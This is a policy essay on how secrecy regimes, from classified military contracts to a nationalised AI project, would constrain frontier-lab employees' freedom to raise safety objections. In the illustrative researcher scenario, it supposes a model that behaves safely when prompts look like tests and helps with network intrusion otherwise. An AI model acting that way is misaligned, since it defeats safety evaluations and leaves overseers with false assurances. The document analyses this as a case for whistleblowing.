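# How classifying frontier AI work would change lab employees' freedom to object

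## What it means to object, and what it means for work to be classified

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Before a model's release, the lab's own employees usually know more than anyone else about how it behaves, and some of them have used that knowledge to argue with managers, sign open letters, resign in public or complain to regulators. They did so as staff of private companies, under employment contracts. Governments protect their own sensitive work by classifying it, which means that an official formally marks information as requiring protection and only authorised people may then receive it. If frontier AI work were classified, the people doing it would have a duty of secrecy to the state as well as to their employer.

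An employee who sees a danger needs to know enough about it to make a case, and she needs someone she may lawfully tell. Ignoring her must also hurt the company, or it can carry on as before. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin says this harm is mainly to recruitment, because companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys and that talent will then be harder to hire and keep. He is campaigning for more such pressure, so he describes its track record as an advocate.

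Classification limits what each employee learns, because even authorised people see only what their task requires. It also reduces the number of people an employee can lawfully tell. Whether it makes objections easier for a lab to ignore is harder to predict. A lab doing secret work still needs scarce researchers, which gives it a reason to listen to them, but the outsiders who could turn a complaint into a scandal may never hear of it.

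### Five ways to object

Lab employees can object by dissenting internally, refusing work, protesting collectively, resigning and stating their reasons, or disclosing information to an outside body or the public.

Internal dissent is objection raised only within the company. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, told the chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company should "pivot to safety". He later said that Altman had claimed to agree but that little changed, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald carried in June 2024. An employee who refuses work keeps the job but declines a task. For example, an engineer might refuse to run the last stage of training on a model she thinks is unsafe.

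Employees can protest collectively, which pools the standing of many people. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that in autumn 2026 dozens of Google DeepMind staff joined an internal discussion of a clause in British contracts that bars them for life from criticising Google, and some posted an emoji reading "1984". Employees can also resign and state their reasons. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the risks of powerful models, left in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products". A third option is disclosure, which means passing information to someone outside the lab. The Information, a technology news site, reports that whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to investigate OpenAI's exit agreements.

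One act can fall under two of these headings. An open letter is a collective protest, and it is also a disclosure if the signatories reveal something the public did not know. Different legal restrictions apply to opinions about an employer and facts about a model. A non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism, would have covered the opinion Leike published even if every fact behind it was public. A confidentiality agreement restricts disclosure of facts that belong to the company, and classification restricts disclosure of facts that the government has decided to protect.

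### What private contracts already forbid

Staff at private labs were never free to say whatever they liked. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares in the company they had already earned.

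Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He was prepared to lose his vested equity, which he put at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. Within a week of the Vox report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would, and it began releasing most of them from the clause, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Altman said he was embarrassed not to have known about the terms.

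A court might never have upheld the agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, collects statements from former employees. One wrote that later legal advice suggested the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, and that they were fairly sure the idea of OpenAI taking back their equity had never occurred to them. The clause evidently worried some people much more than others. But a threat that may be unenforceable can still deter employees who take it seriously, and few want to be the one who challenges it in court.

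On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. *A Right to Warn* argues that companies have much non-public information about the risks of their systems and only weak duties to share it, so employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. It adds that confidentiality agreements stop those employees from telling anyone except the company. The signatories thought ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

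They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and no use of vested equity to punish it;
- an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- a culture in which staff may raise risks in public, so long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

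In the fourth principle, the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first, and they never claimed a general right to publish.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards them. In October 2024 it became the first frontier lab to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) covered AI safety only where someone had broken a law, a regulation or a company policy, which was the gap criticised in the letter. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, defines a safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Staff may report to outside public authorities, such as regulators, law enforcement and Congress, without telling OpenAI first. The policy does not list journalists among these authorities, although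 an appendix for European Union staff notes that the law there may protect disclosure to the media in limited circumstances.

The new policy still bars employees from disclosing trade secrets, except in legally protected reports. In the announcement that accompanied it, OpenAI justified this by citing the technology's implications for US national security (OpenAI, 2026). A private employer was already using the government's argument for secrecy, though it could enforce that secrecy only by contract.

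Other labs have done less. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) campaigns for companies to publish these policies. It credits Anthropic with publishing one on breaches of its own safety rules and lists xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having published none. Google's lifetime clause became public only in October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned over the company's military work and told the BBC about the clause. British law voids such a clause to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, which is a report that the law shields from retaliation. Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and it dropped the post-employment ban for new hires, but IBTimes UK reported in November that existing contracts had not changed.

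A written policy is also weak evidence of what happens to an employee who uses it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the three writers think that uncertainty is itself a warning to the remaining employees. In October, Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cited further firings at OpenAI as evidence against self-policing. He works with AI whistleblowers and argues from their side, but the difficulty of proving why someone was fired would trouble a neutral observer too.

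### What classification adds

In the United States, the rules on classified information come mostly from presidential executive orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, and nuclear weapons information has its own statute. Barack Obama signed the current order in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, confirmed in August 2026 that the order still defines the rules.

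ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2009) sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision, meaning the president, the vice president, or an agency head or other government official given that authority in writing. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must also fall within one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence sources, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. Finally, the official must be able to identify or describe damage to national security that could reasonably follow from its release.

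A lab's managers therefore cannot classify anything. Under this order, an official can classify research at a company with no government ties only if the government first gains ownership or control of the information.

Information is classified as "Confidential" if its release could be expected to cause damage, "Secret" if the damage could be serious, and "Top Secret" if it could be exceptionally grave. The lowest label causes confusion because companies use "confidential" for unclassified information such as salary tables and training methods. Agencies also handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified.

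The practical difference is who can lift the restriction. OpenAI released its former employees within days because they had made their promise to OpenAI. Only government officials can declassify information, so the head of a lab holding classified results could agree entirely with an employee's complaint and still have no power to let her publish the results. If an official cannot set an earlier date for declassification, the information usually stays classified for ten years, and the period can be up to twenty-five. Information that has appeared in a newspaper without authorisation remains classified, and the people who hold it officially must continue to treat it that way.

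Access to classified information depends on three separate permissions. A security clearance is the government's decision that a person is eligible to receive classified information, and a facility clearance is its decision that a company or site is eligible to hold it. The third is need-to-know, which limits a cleared person to the classified information required for their task. The employee must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement with the government. A researcher with a Top Secret clearance who works in a cleared building may still have no right to read the test results of the team in the next room. She also cannot take her own results home to think them over, because they are not allowed to leave official premises without authorisation.

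Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. These limits depend largely on the official's purpose, though, and a document can both embarrass an agency and contain a real secret.

### A researcher with a finding

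Suppose a safety researcher at a frontier lab is testing a new model before release. She finds that it refuses to help break into a computer network when the prompts look like an evaluation, but helps when they look like ordinary customer traffic. The lab's safety tests have therefore understated the danger. Her managers read her memo on the finding, judge the effect to be small, and intend to deploy the model anyway.

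If the lab is private and follows OpenAI's 2026 policy, she can take the matter to the compliance team, anonymously if she prefers, and the team can pass it to senior leadership or the board's safety committee. The team examines whether the right people made the decision with sufficient information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation, and the decision may stand. She can also use the California attorney general's hotline, which the policy mentions for reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues.

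Refusing to work on the launch is riskier. The policy bars retaliation for "refusing to participate in misconduct", and misconduct means breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. She has a case if the launch breaches the lab's own testing rules, but little protection if her managers have merely used poor judgment. She can resign and say she thinks the model is unsafe, but she cannot post the transcripts.

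Now suppose that the lab does the same work for the government and an official classifies her finding. The official would have a legitimate reason, since a description of how to bypass the model's safeguards would be useful to an attacker, and the order that ISOO publishes lists the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems among the categories of information that can be classified. She might even start the process herself, because a contractor's employee who produces something she believes requires classification must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

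From then on, the restriction also covers what she writes about the classified material, because anyone who summarises or extracts it must carry its markings over to the new document. A memo describing the test results can go only to colleagues who hold a clearance and need to know. That may exclude people whose support she wants, such as an outside expert or a friend on another team. Authors must mark which portions of a document are unclassified and, where practicable, should put the classified portions in a separate annex. She may therefore still have something to show more people, but the unclassified portions are unlikely to persuade them.

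She can challenge the classification. The order encourages people who lawfully hold information to do so, forbids retribution, and provides for an impartial review and an appeal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of which reached it because an agency had missed its own deadline. A model due to launch in a few weeks would be out long before the panel ruled. If she won, the panel would have decided only that the finding need not be secret, and the people who had already decided to deploy the model would still control that decision.

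She could then resign and write to her colleagues, as Kokotajlo did, that she had lost confidence in the people in charge, but she would have to leave behind the transcripts that might convince them.

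## From classified contracts to a state project: five arrangements

How far secrecy would reach into a lab depends on what the government takes over. The five arrangements below range from a company selling one model to the military, which can leave its researchers as free as before, to its whole staff becoming federal employees on a secret programme. They differ in who employs the staff, what is secret, and who needs a security clearance.

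| Arrangement | Who employs the staff | What is secret | Who needs a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified sales | The company | How the government uses the models, and the data it gives them | The staff who install or support the models on secret networks |
| Vetted company | The company | Threat intelligence and some government tests, but not the research | Few people, though the government helps to screen many more |
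| Classified research | The company | Research results, model weights, or both | Everyone who works directly with the secret material |
| Contractor-run state laboratory | A contractor that runs the site for the government | Most of the technical work | Nearly all technical staff |
| Government agency project | The government | Most of the technical work | Nearly all staff |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. Screening means background checks that help an employer decide whom to trust, and passing them does not give someone a clearance. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, is the standard example of a contractor-run state laboratory. The Department of Energy owns the site, and a contractor employs the scientists. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, relies mostly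 on government employees, as a government agency project would.

A company can be in more than one of these arrangements at once. By late 2026, classified sales were under way and the government had begun to put parts of the vetted-company arrangement in place. Classified research, a contractor-run laboratory and an agency project were still proposals.

### Selling models for secret use

In May 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* includes the announcement and presents the agreements as a historic step.

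A sale of this kind changes little in law for most of a lab's staff. A researcher who trains the model at headquarters needs no clearance and can argue about its flaws as she did before, but she may never learn what the customer does with the copy on the secret network. A colleague who supports the model on that network might see it fail, or see a use that would alarm her, but he holds classified information and cannot simply tell her. Between them they might have the evidence for a strong objection but be unable to combine it.

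The rules for these sales come largely from a memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to agencies rather than companies, so its requirements apply to labs mainly through contracts. It is in force and replaced a memorandum that Joe Biden signed in October 2024.

Section 2(c) most affects a lab's power to act on an objection. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppose the researcher from the previous section, who found that a model behaved well only when it seemed to be under test, convinced her managers a month after delivery. They could stop selling the model to the public, but they could not switch off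 the military's copy and would need permission to repair it. An employee who wants to stop a military deployment therefore has to persuade her employer before delivery, or persuade both her employer and the military afterwards.

The government has a serious reason for the clause. A commander cannot plan an operation around a tool that its maker might withdraw halfway through. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, who ran a Pentagon office on emerging capabilities, assess the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen reads the clause as a response to the government's dependence on technology it did not design and cannot replicate. He thinks it settles who controls a system once the military has it, but it does not settle who decides which uses are lawful. He wants Congress to settle that question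 instead of leaving the executive to interpret its own limits.

Under section 3(b), agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can waive it for up to a year where national security requires, but must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note for contractors, treats the clause as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The wording suggests that one refusal would not be enough to end a contract, but no one has defined how many refusals make a pattern, so a cautious manager may avoid refusing at all.

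Section 3(d) provides for a classified annex, due by 3 September 2026. If a manager tells an uncleared engineer that the government requires a feature, and the requirement is in the annex, the engineer has to take the manager's word for it.

The memorandum also contains limits that an objecting employee might want to invoke. Section 2(d) bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance. Yet under section 7 nobody can enforce the memorandum against the government in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, calls the commitments to constitutional rights "lip service". Horowitz finds more continuity than change from Biden's policy and approves of the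 emphasis on human responsibility, but he doubts that many people will trust this White House to carry it out.

A newer rule affects what companies can tell Congress. On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency at once when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. According to Crowell & Moring, the order also covers subcontractors and requires contractors to obey instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. These duties fall on the company and apply whether or not the material is classified. A lab that wanted to answer a committee's questions about a military contract would first have to tell the contracting agency.

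### What happened to Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied Claude, its family of models, to the Pentagon since 2024 under a contract that ruled out its use for lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but in February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop either limit. The government's response shows what a company can suffer for objecting on principle.

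On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. They ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which recounts these events, calls the government's record in support of its actions "slim". Hegseth also said that Anthropic would continue serving his department for up to six months, which *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* describes as hard to reconcile with the ban.

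The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to bring challenges in two courts. The California case concerned a military procurement law that defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will compromise a sensitive system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. She held that the designation did not fit the statute and that it was unconstitutional retaliation against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Her permanent injunction blocks that designation and the related enforcement.

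The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which had declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the matter. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which the risk can come from "any person". On 25 September the court upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the evidence the majority accepted. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority thought this fear reasonable and did not require proof that Anthropic meant harm. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft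 Henderson, would have required malicious intent.

The majority's reasoning went beyond switches and updates. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Training a model to decline certain requests is ordinary safety work at a frontier lab. On this reasoning, a researcher who persuades colleagues to train a model to refuse a new kind of request may also give the Pentagon grounds to exclude the company.

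The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which may be the most important part of the dispute for employees. Lin saw punishment for public speech, while the appeals majority found no connection with Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal of a contract term. If the appeals court's view prevails, a lab may criticise the government in public but risks exclusion if it seeks contract restrictions based on the same criticism. Employees who object to military work usually want such restrictions, and their managers can now cite Anthropic's exclusion as a reason to refuse.

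Supporters of the Pentagon think the company asked for too much. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". He argues, however, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical tool. This argument supports the Pentagon's right to buy elsewhere, but it is a weaker justification for requiring contractors to cut commercial ties unrelated to any military system.

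On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open in late November. Unless the court changes course, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts while the California injunction blocks the wider ban.

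Anthropic survived the exclusion. It says it lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has verified the figure. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays that claim from Reuters and Al Jazeera, also reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. A lab with huge commercial revenue can apparently afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. A smaller company that depends on defence contracts might not survive the same treatment, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the power may now reach any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with military needs.

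The case is weaker evidence about individual employees. The government sanctioned the products and contracts of a company whose leadership had chosen to resist. An employee at a lab that had accepted the Pentagon's terms would first have to object to her own management.

### Government help with screening and security

The argument for the vetted company starts with the risk of theft. A foreign state that copies a model's weights gets the product of billions of dollars of research, and no one can take the copy back. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, described 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing staff to breaking into servers. They also defined five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states when they make theft a priority. They judged that labs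 could not reach that level without help from national security agencies.

Section 4(c) of the White House memorandum offers help of this kind. It directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to develop partnerships with "willing" companies by 3 October 2026. The help could include threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, better protection for data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting". Section 4(c) does not oblige a lab to accept, and accepting would not classify its research.

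The brief mention of vetting does not specify which staff a company would screen, what would count against them, whether the government or the employer would see the results, or how someone could appeal. An employee might have no secrecy agreement with the state and still have to pass a test that the state helped design. An outspoken critic would have little to fear if screeners looked for financial trouble or contact with foreign intelligence officers, but would have a reason to keep quiet, long before any work was classified, if they treated past protest as a sign that someone may leak.

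Two other provisions could bring staff closer to the government. Section 4(b) orders a plan for computing resources, including new AI computing facilities "with the appropriate high security requirements" and a range for testing AI in national security settings. The facilities would serve the government, but researchers who needed to use them might have to accept the conditions of entry. Section 5(b) calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security problems. Crowell & Moring note that the memorandum does not explain how the reserve would work, and ask whether companies that want Pentagon business might come to be expected to take part.

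On 2 June, three days before the memorandum, Trump signed an executive order that involves the NSA in judging commercial models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains the procedure. Agencies led by the NSA had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They also had to set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision on each model after consulting other officials. Developers may ask whether a model they are building qualifies. They may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together.

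Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for compulsory licensing or approval before release. Ropes & Gray nonetheless expect that a voluntary scheme may become a standard that companies feel unable to ignore, particularly once their competitors join. They also note that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, because the test is secret.

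The secret threshold brings classified information into an otherwise unclassified company. The order allows officials to share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A security researcher at a lab might think the NSA's test misses an important danger. Without access to the test she can only guess, and even with access she can explain the flaw in detail only to others who are allowed to know.

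Officials then wrote a framework to put the voluntary reviews into practice. The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time, but it refused to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order does not classify the framework, but an official told Axios that the government has no duty to "broadcast" a document merely because it is unclassified. Because such a document carries no classification marking, the rules for challenging a classification can't be used to get it released.

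Neither the White House nor any lab has published the framework's text, so outsiders know its contents only through unnamed people whom the White House had briefed. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Neither condition is clearly defined. During a review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it, and limit their own employees' access. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions.

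In September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model to the process and that the review had been "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that companies need not publish the results of a review or admit that they took part in one. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, has asked the White House to release the framework. For now, an employee who believes that her company misled the reviewers has no public standard to cite.

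Congress could make the vetted company compulsory. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November 2026 elections, Wiblin thinks lawmakers might require labs to protect their weights against Chinese theft before training more powerful models. He also sees weaker signs of large majorities for whistleblower protection for AI staff. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin is again writing as an advocate, but his list shows that Congress could pass the two measures together. Tighter security without protected channels would leave employees with more to lose when they object.

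### Classifying the research itself

Under classified research, a lab would remain a private employer, but the government's secrecy rules would cover its discoveries. The current executive order on classification would require the government to gain ownership or control of the research before classifying it.

The simplest arrangement is a contract. The government could pay for a particular line of research, such as a model built to find weaknesses in foreign networks, on the condition that it controls the results. Only the staff on that project would need clearances. But if the project became the lab's most important work, ambitious researchers would want to join it, and the unclassified part of the company could stagnate.

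Congress could also write a new law. For nuclear weapons, it created a category called Restricted Data, which makes information secret from its creation, whoever creates it. A narrower precedent is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application, even if it was made without public money. A lab can avoid that law by keeping its training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for a patent. A statute that treated advanced AI like nuclear weapons would apply even if the lab never sought a patent.

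A law of this kind could classify only the weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings would then need clearances, but colleagues who test it by typing questions might not. A safety finding could remain unclassified unless it revealed something dangerous about the model. Classifying the weights would be hard to combine with selling an ordinary product, because a company that serves millions of customers has to store the weights in commercial data centres around the world. It therefore seems more likely for models that a lab keeps to itself, which are also the models the public would know least about.

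In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, argued for stronger security measures because American labs and data centres could not withstand determined Chinese spying or sabotage. They also held that engineers would have to build security into a national project from the start, since adding it to finished facilities would be slow and expensive. Their argument supports tighter control of buildings, supply chains and staff, all of which the vetted company could provide to some extent. It does not by itself show that research results need to be classified.

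Critics of classification can accept that theft is a danger and still think secrecy does too much harm. AI researchers find one another's mistakes by comparing results, and a lab that splits its staff into cleared and uncleared groups will find fewer of them. Many frontier researchers are foreign citizens, and the usual rules would exclude most of them. A government might still accept these losses if it believed a rival state was about to steal a decisive technology. The strength of the case for classification depends on how likely theft is under the weaker arrangement, which outsiders cannot easily check because the best evidence about foreign spying is classified.

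### Proposals for a state project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast of a state project, predicting that the US government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought labs, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, with the labs joining more or less voluntarily rather than simply being seized. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The result would resemble classified research at first and a contractor-run state laboratory later, depending on who owned the site and gave the orders.

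Aschenbrenner had two main reasons. He believed that private labs could not protect their secrets from China, and he thought a technology with such military power needed a public chain of command. "No startup can handle superintelligence," he wrote, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He was open about expecting staff to face strict vetting, constant monitoring, rigid separation of information and less freedom to leave. His case thus depends on accepting many of the restrictions that would make it harder for employees to object.

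A few months later the idea reached Congress. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises lawmakers on relations with China, put a proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program" at the top of its 2024 annual report. The program would aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental work, before China did. Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, it would rely on private companies. Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre firms, and the secretary of defense would give their supplies the highest priority rating. Staff could have stayed with their current employers. The proposal set out how the program would be funded but didn't specify who would need a clearance.

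Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang criticized the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs an AI safety centre, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then led Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers. They argued that China would notice a huge American project and might sabotage it rather than wait for the United States to dominate. A race would then make both countries less safe. Their objection applies to any openly declared push for superiority, whoever employs the researchers, so it is an objection to the Commission's goal more than to public ownership itself.

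Some people want public ownership for domestic reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October after months of public warnings from lab employees, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says that oligarchs should not control it while other people's jobs, freedom and lives are at risk. Nationalization would answer his complaint about private power, but it could create very different workplaces. The government could own a company and leave its research public, or it could classify the same researchers' work. Employees would gain little if the government were harder to question than the private owner had been. Whether a state project would concentrate power more dangerously than a secretive company is a separate dispute.

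Opponents such as Adam Thierer reject government control altogether. He makes his case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Thierer observes that every major technological revolution has brought demands for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs, and he sees the demands about AI as the latest example. This history is a reason to be suspicious of such proposals, but it cannot settle whether AI resembles the earlier technologies that governments left mostly in private hands, or nuclear weapons, which they did not.

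Donald Trump has suggested a milder arrangement. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he told TIME "I might" when asked about investing in the two companies. The model would be the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel's common stock for $8.9 billion, which came without a board seat. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5%, which would be worth about $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks. The government held no stake in either company when Trump spoke.

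A passive government shareholding would not move a lab into any of the secret arrangements. Staff would still work for the company, their research would remain unclassified, and nobody would need a clearance. The shareholding could still affect their freedom to object in a subtler way. A government with billions of dollars in a lab's shares would lose money if an employee's disclosure lowered the price, and the same government would be the regulator she might complain to. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) criticises the stakes on other grounds, mocking politicians who called Democrats socialists and now welcome public ownership of private firms, though the stakes could be good policy even if those politicians are hypocrites.

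Fewer people have argued in detail for a government agency project, but existing rules would allow a small one. Under section 2(b) of the White House memorandum, agencies may develop AI internally when security or mission needs make a commercial product unsuitable. Under section 5(a), they are to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists. An agency could build a specialised model for intelligence work under these clauses. Matching a frontier lab would take far more money and computing power, and the agency would have to persuade researchers to give up private-sector pay.

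### Which powers the government could use

The government can already put strong pressure on a lab through its purchasing. It can refuse to buy from the lab, end the lab's contracts and, under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 supply-chain law, keep the lab's products out of other companies' defence work. These powers can push a lab towards the classified-sales or vetted-company arrangement. The government cannot use them to classify the lab's own research, and they are weaker when the lab earns most of its money elsewhere.

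The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further. Congress passed it during the Korean War to let the president direct industry towards military needs, and must renew most of it periodically. Its main power lets the president require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence and to perform it ahead of other work. He could use it to make a lab serve the Pentagon before its commercial customers, or to send scarce chips to a favoured project. Another section lets the government demand information from industry. Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on the training and testing of their largest models, under an order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

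It is less clear whether the Act could make a lab remove a model's safeguards. The regulations allow a company to reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that a model without safeguards is a different product and that its limits on use are regular terms. The government could answer that it wants the same model and that the Act exists to override a seller's preferences in an emergency. A court would also have to consider any claim that forcing a company to retrain its model violates its freedom of speech.

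The Act does not provide a way to take over a lab. The original version let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. In 1952, after Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A president would therefore probably need a new statute to turn a frontier lab into a state laboratory against its owners' wishes. The Constitution would also require the government to pay fair compensation, which for OpenAI or Anthropic could exceed a trillion dollars. An agreement with the owners, as Aschenbrenner imagined, would avoid much of this difficulty.

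Employees are in a different position from chips and data centres. The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence contracts first, but it expressly excludes employment contracts. He could order a lab to do the government's work before anyone else's, but the Act would not let him order its researchers to stay.

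## Clearances and secure sites: what staff must accept and how access is withdrawn

If the government classifies a lab's work, it can decide which of the lab's researchers may continue that work. It first approves the company and then each person, and it can later withdraw either approval.

### How a lab becomes a cleared company

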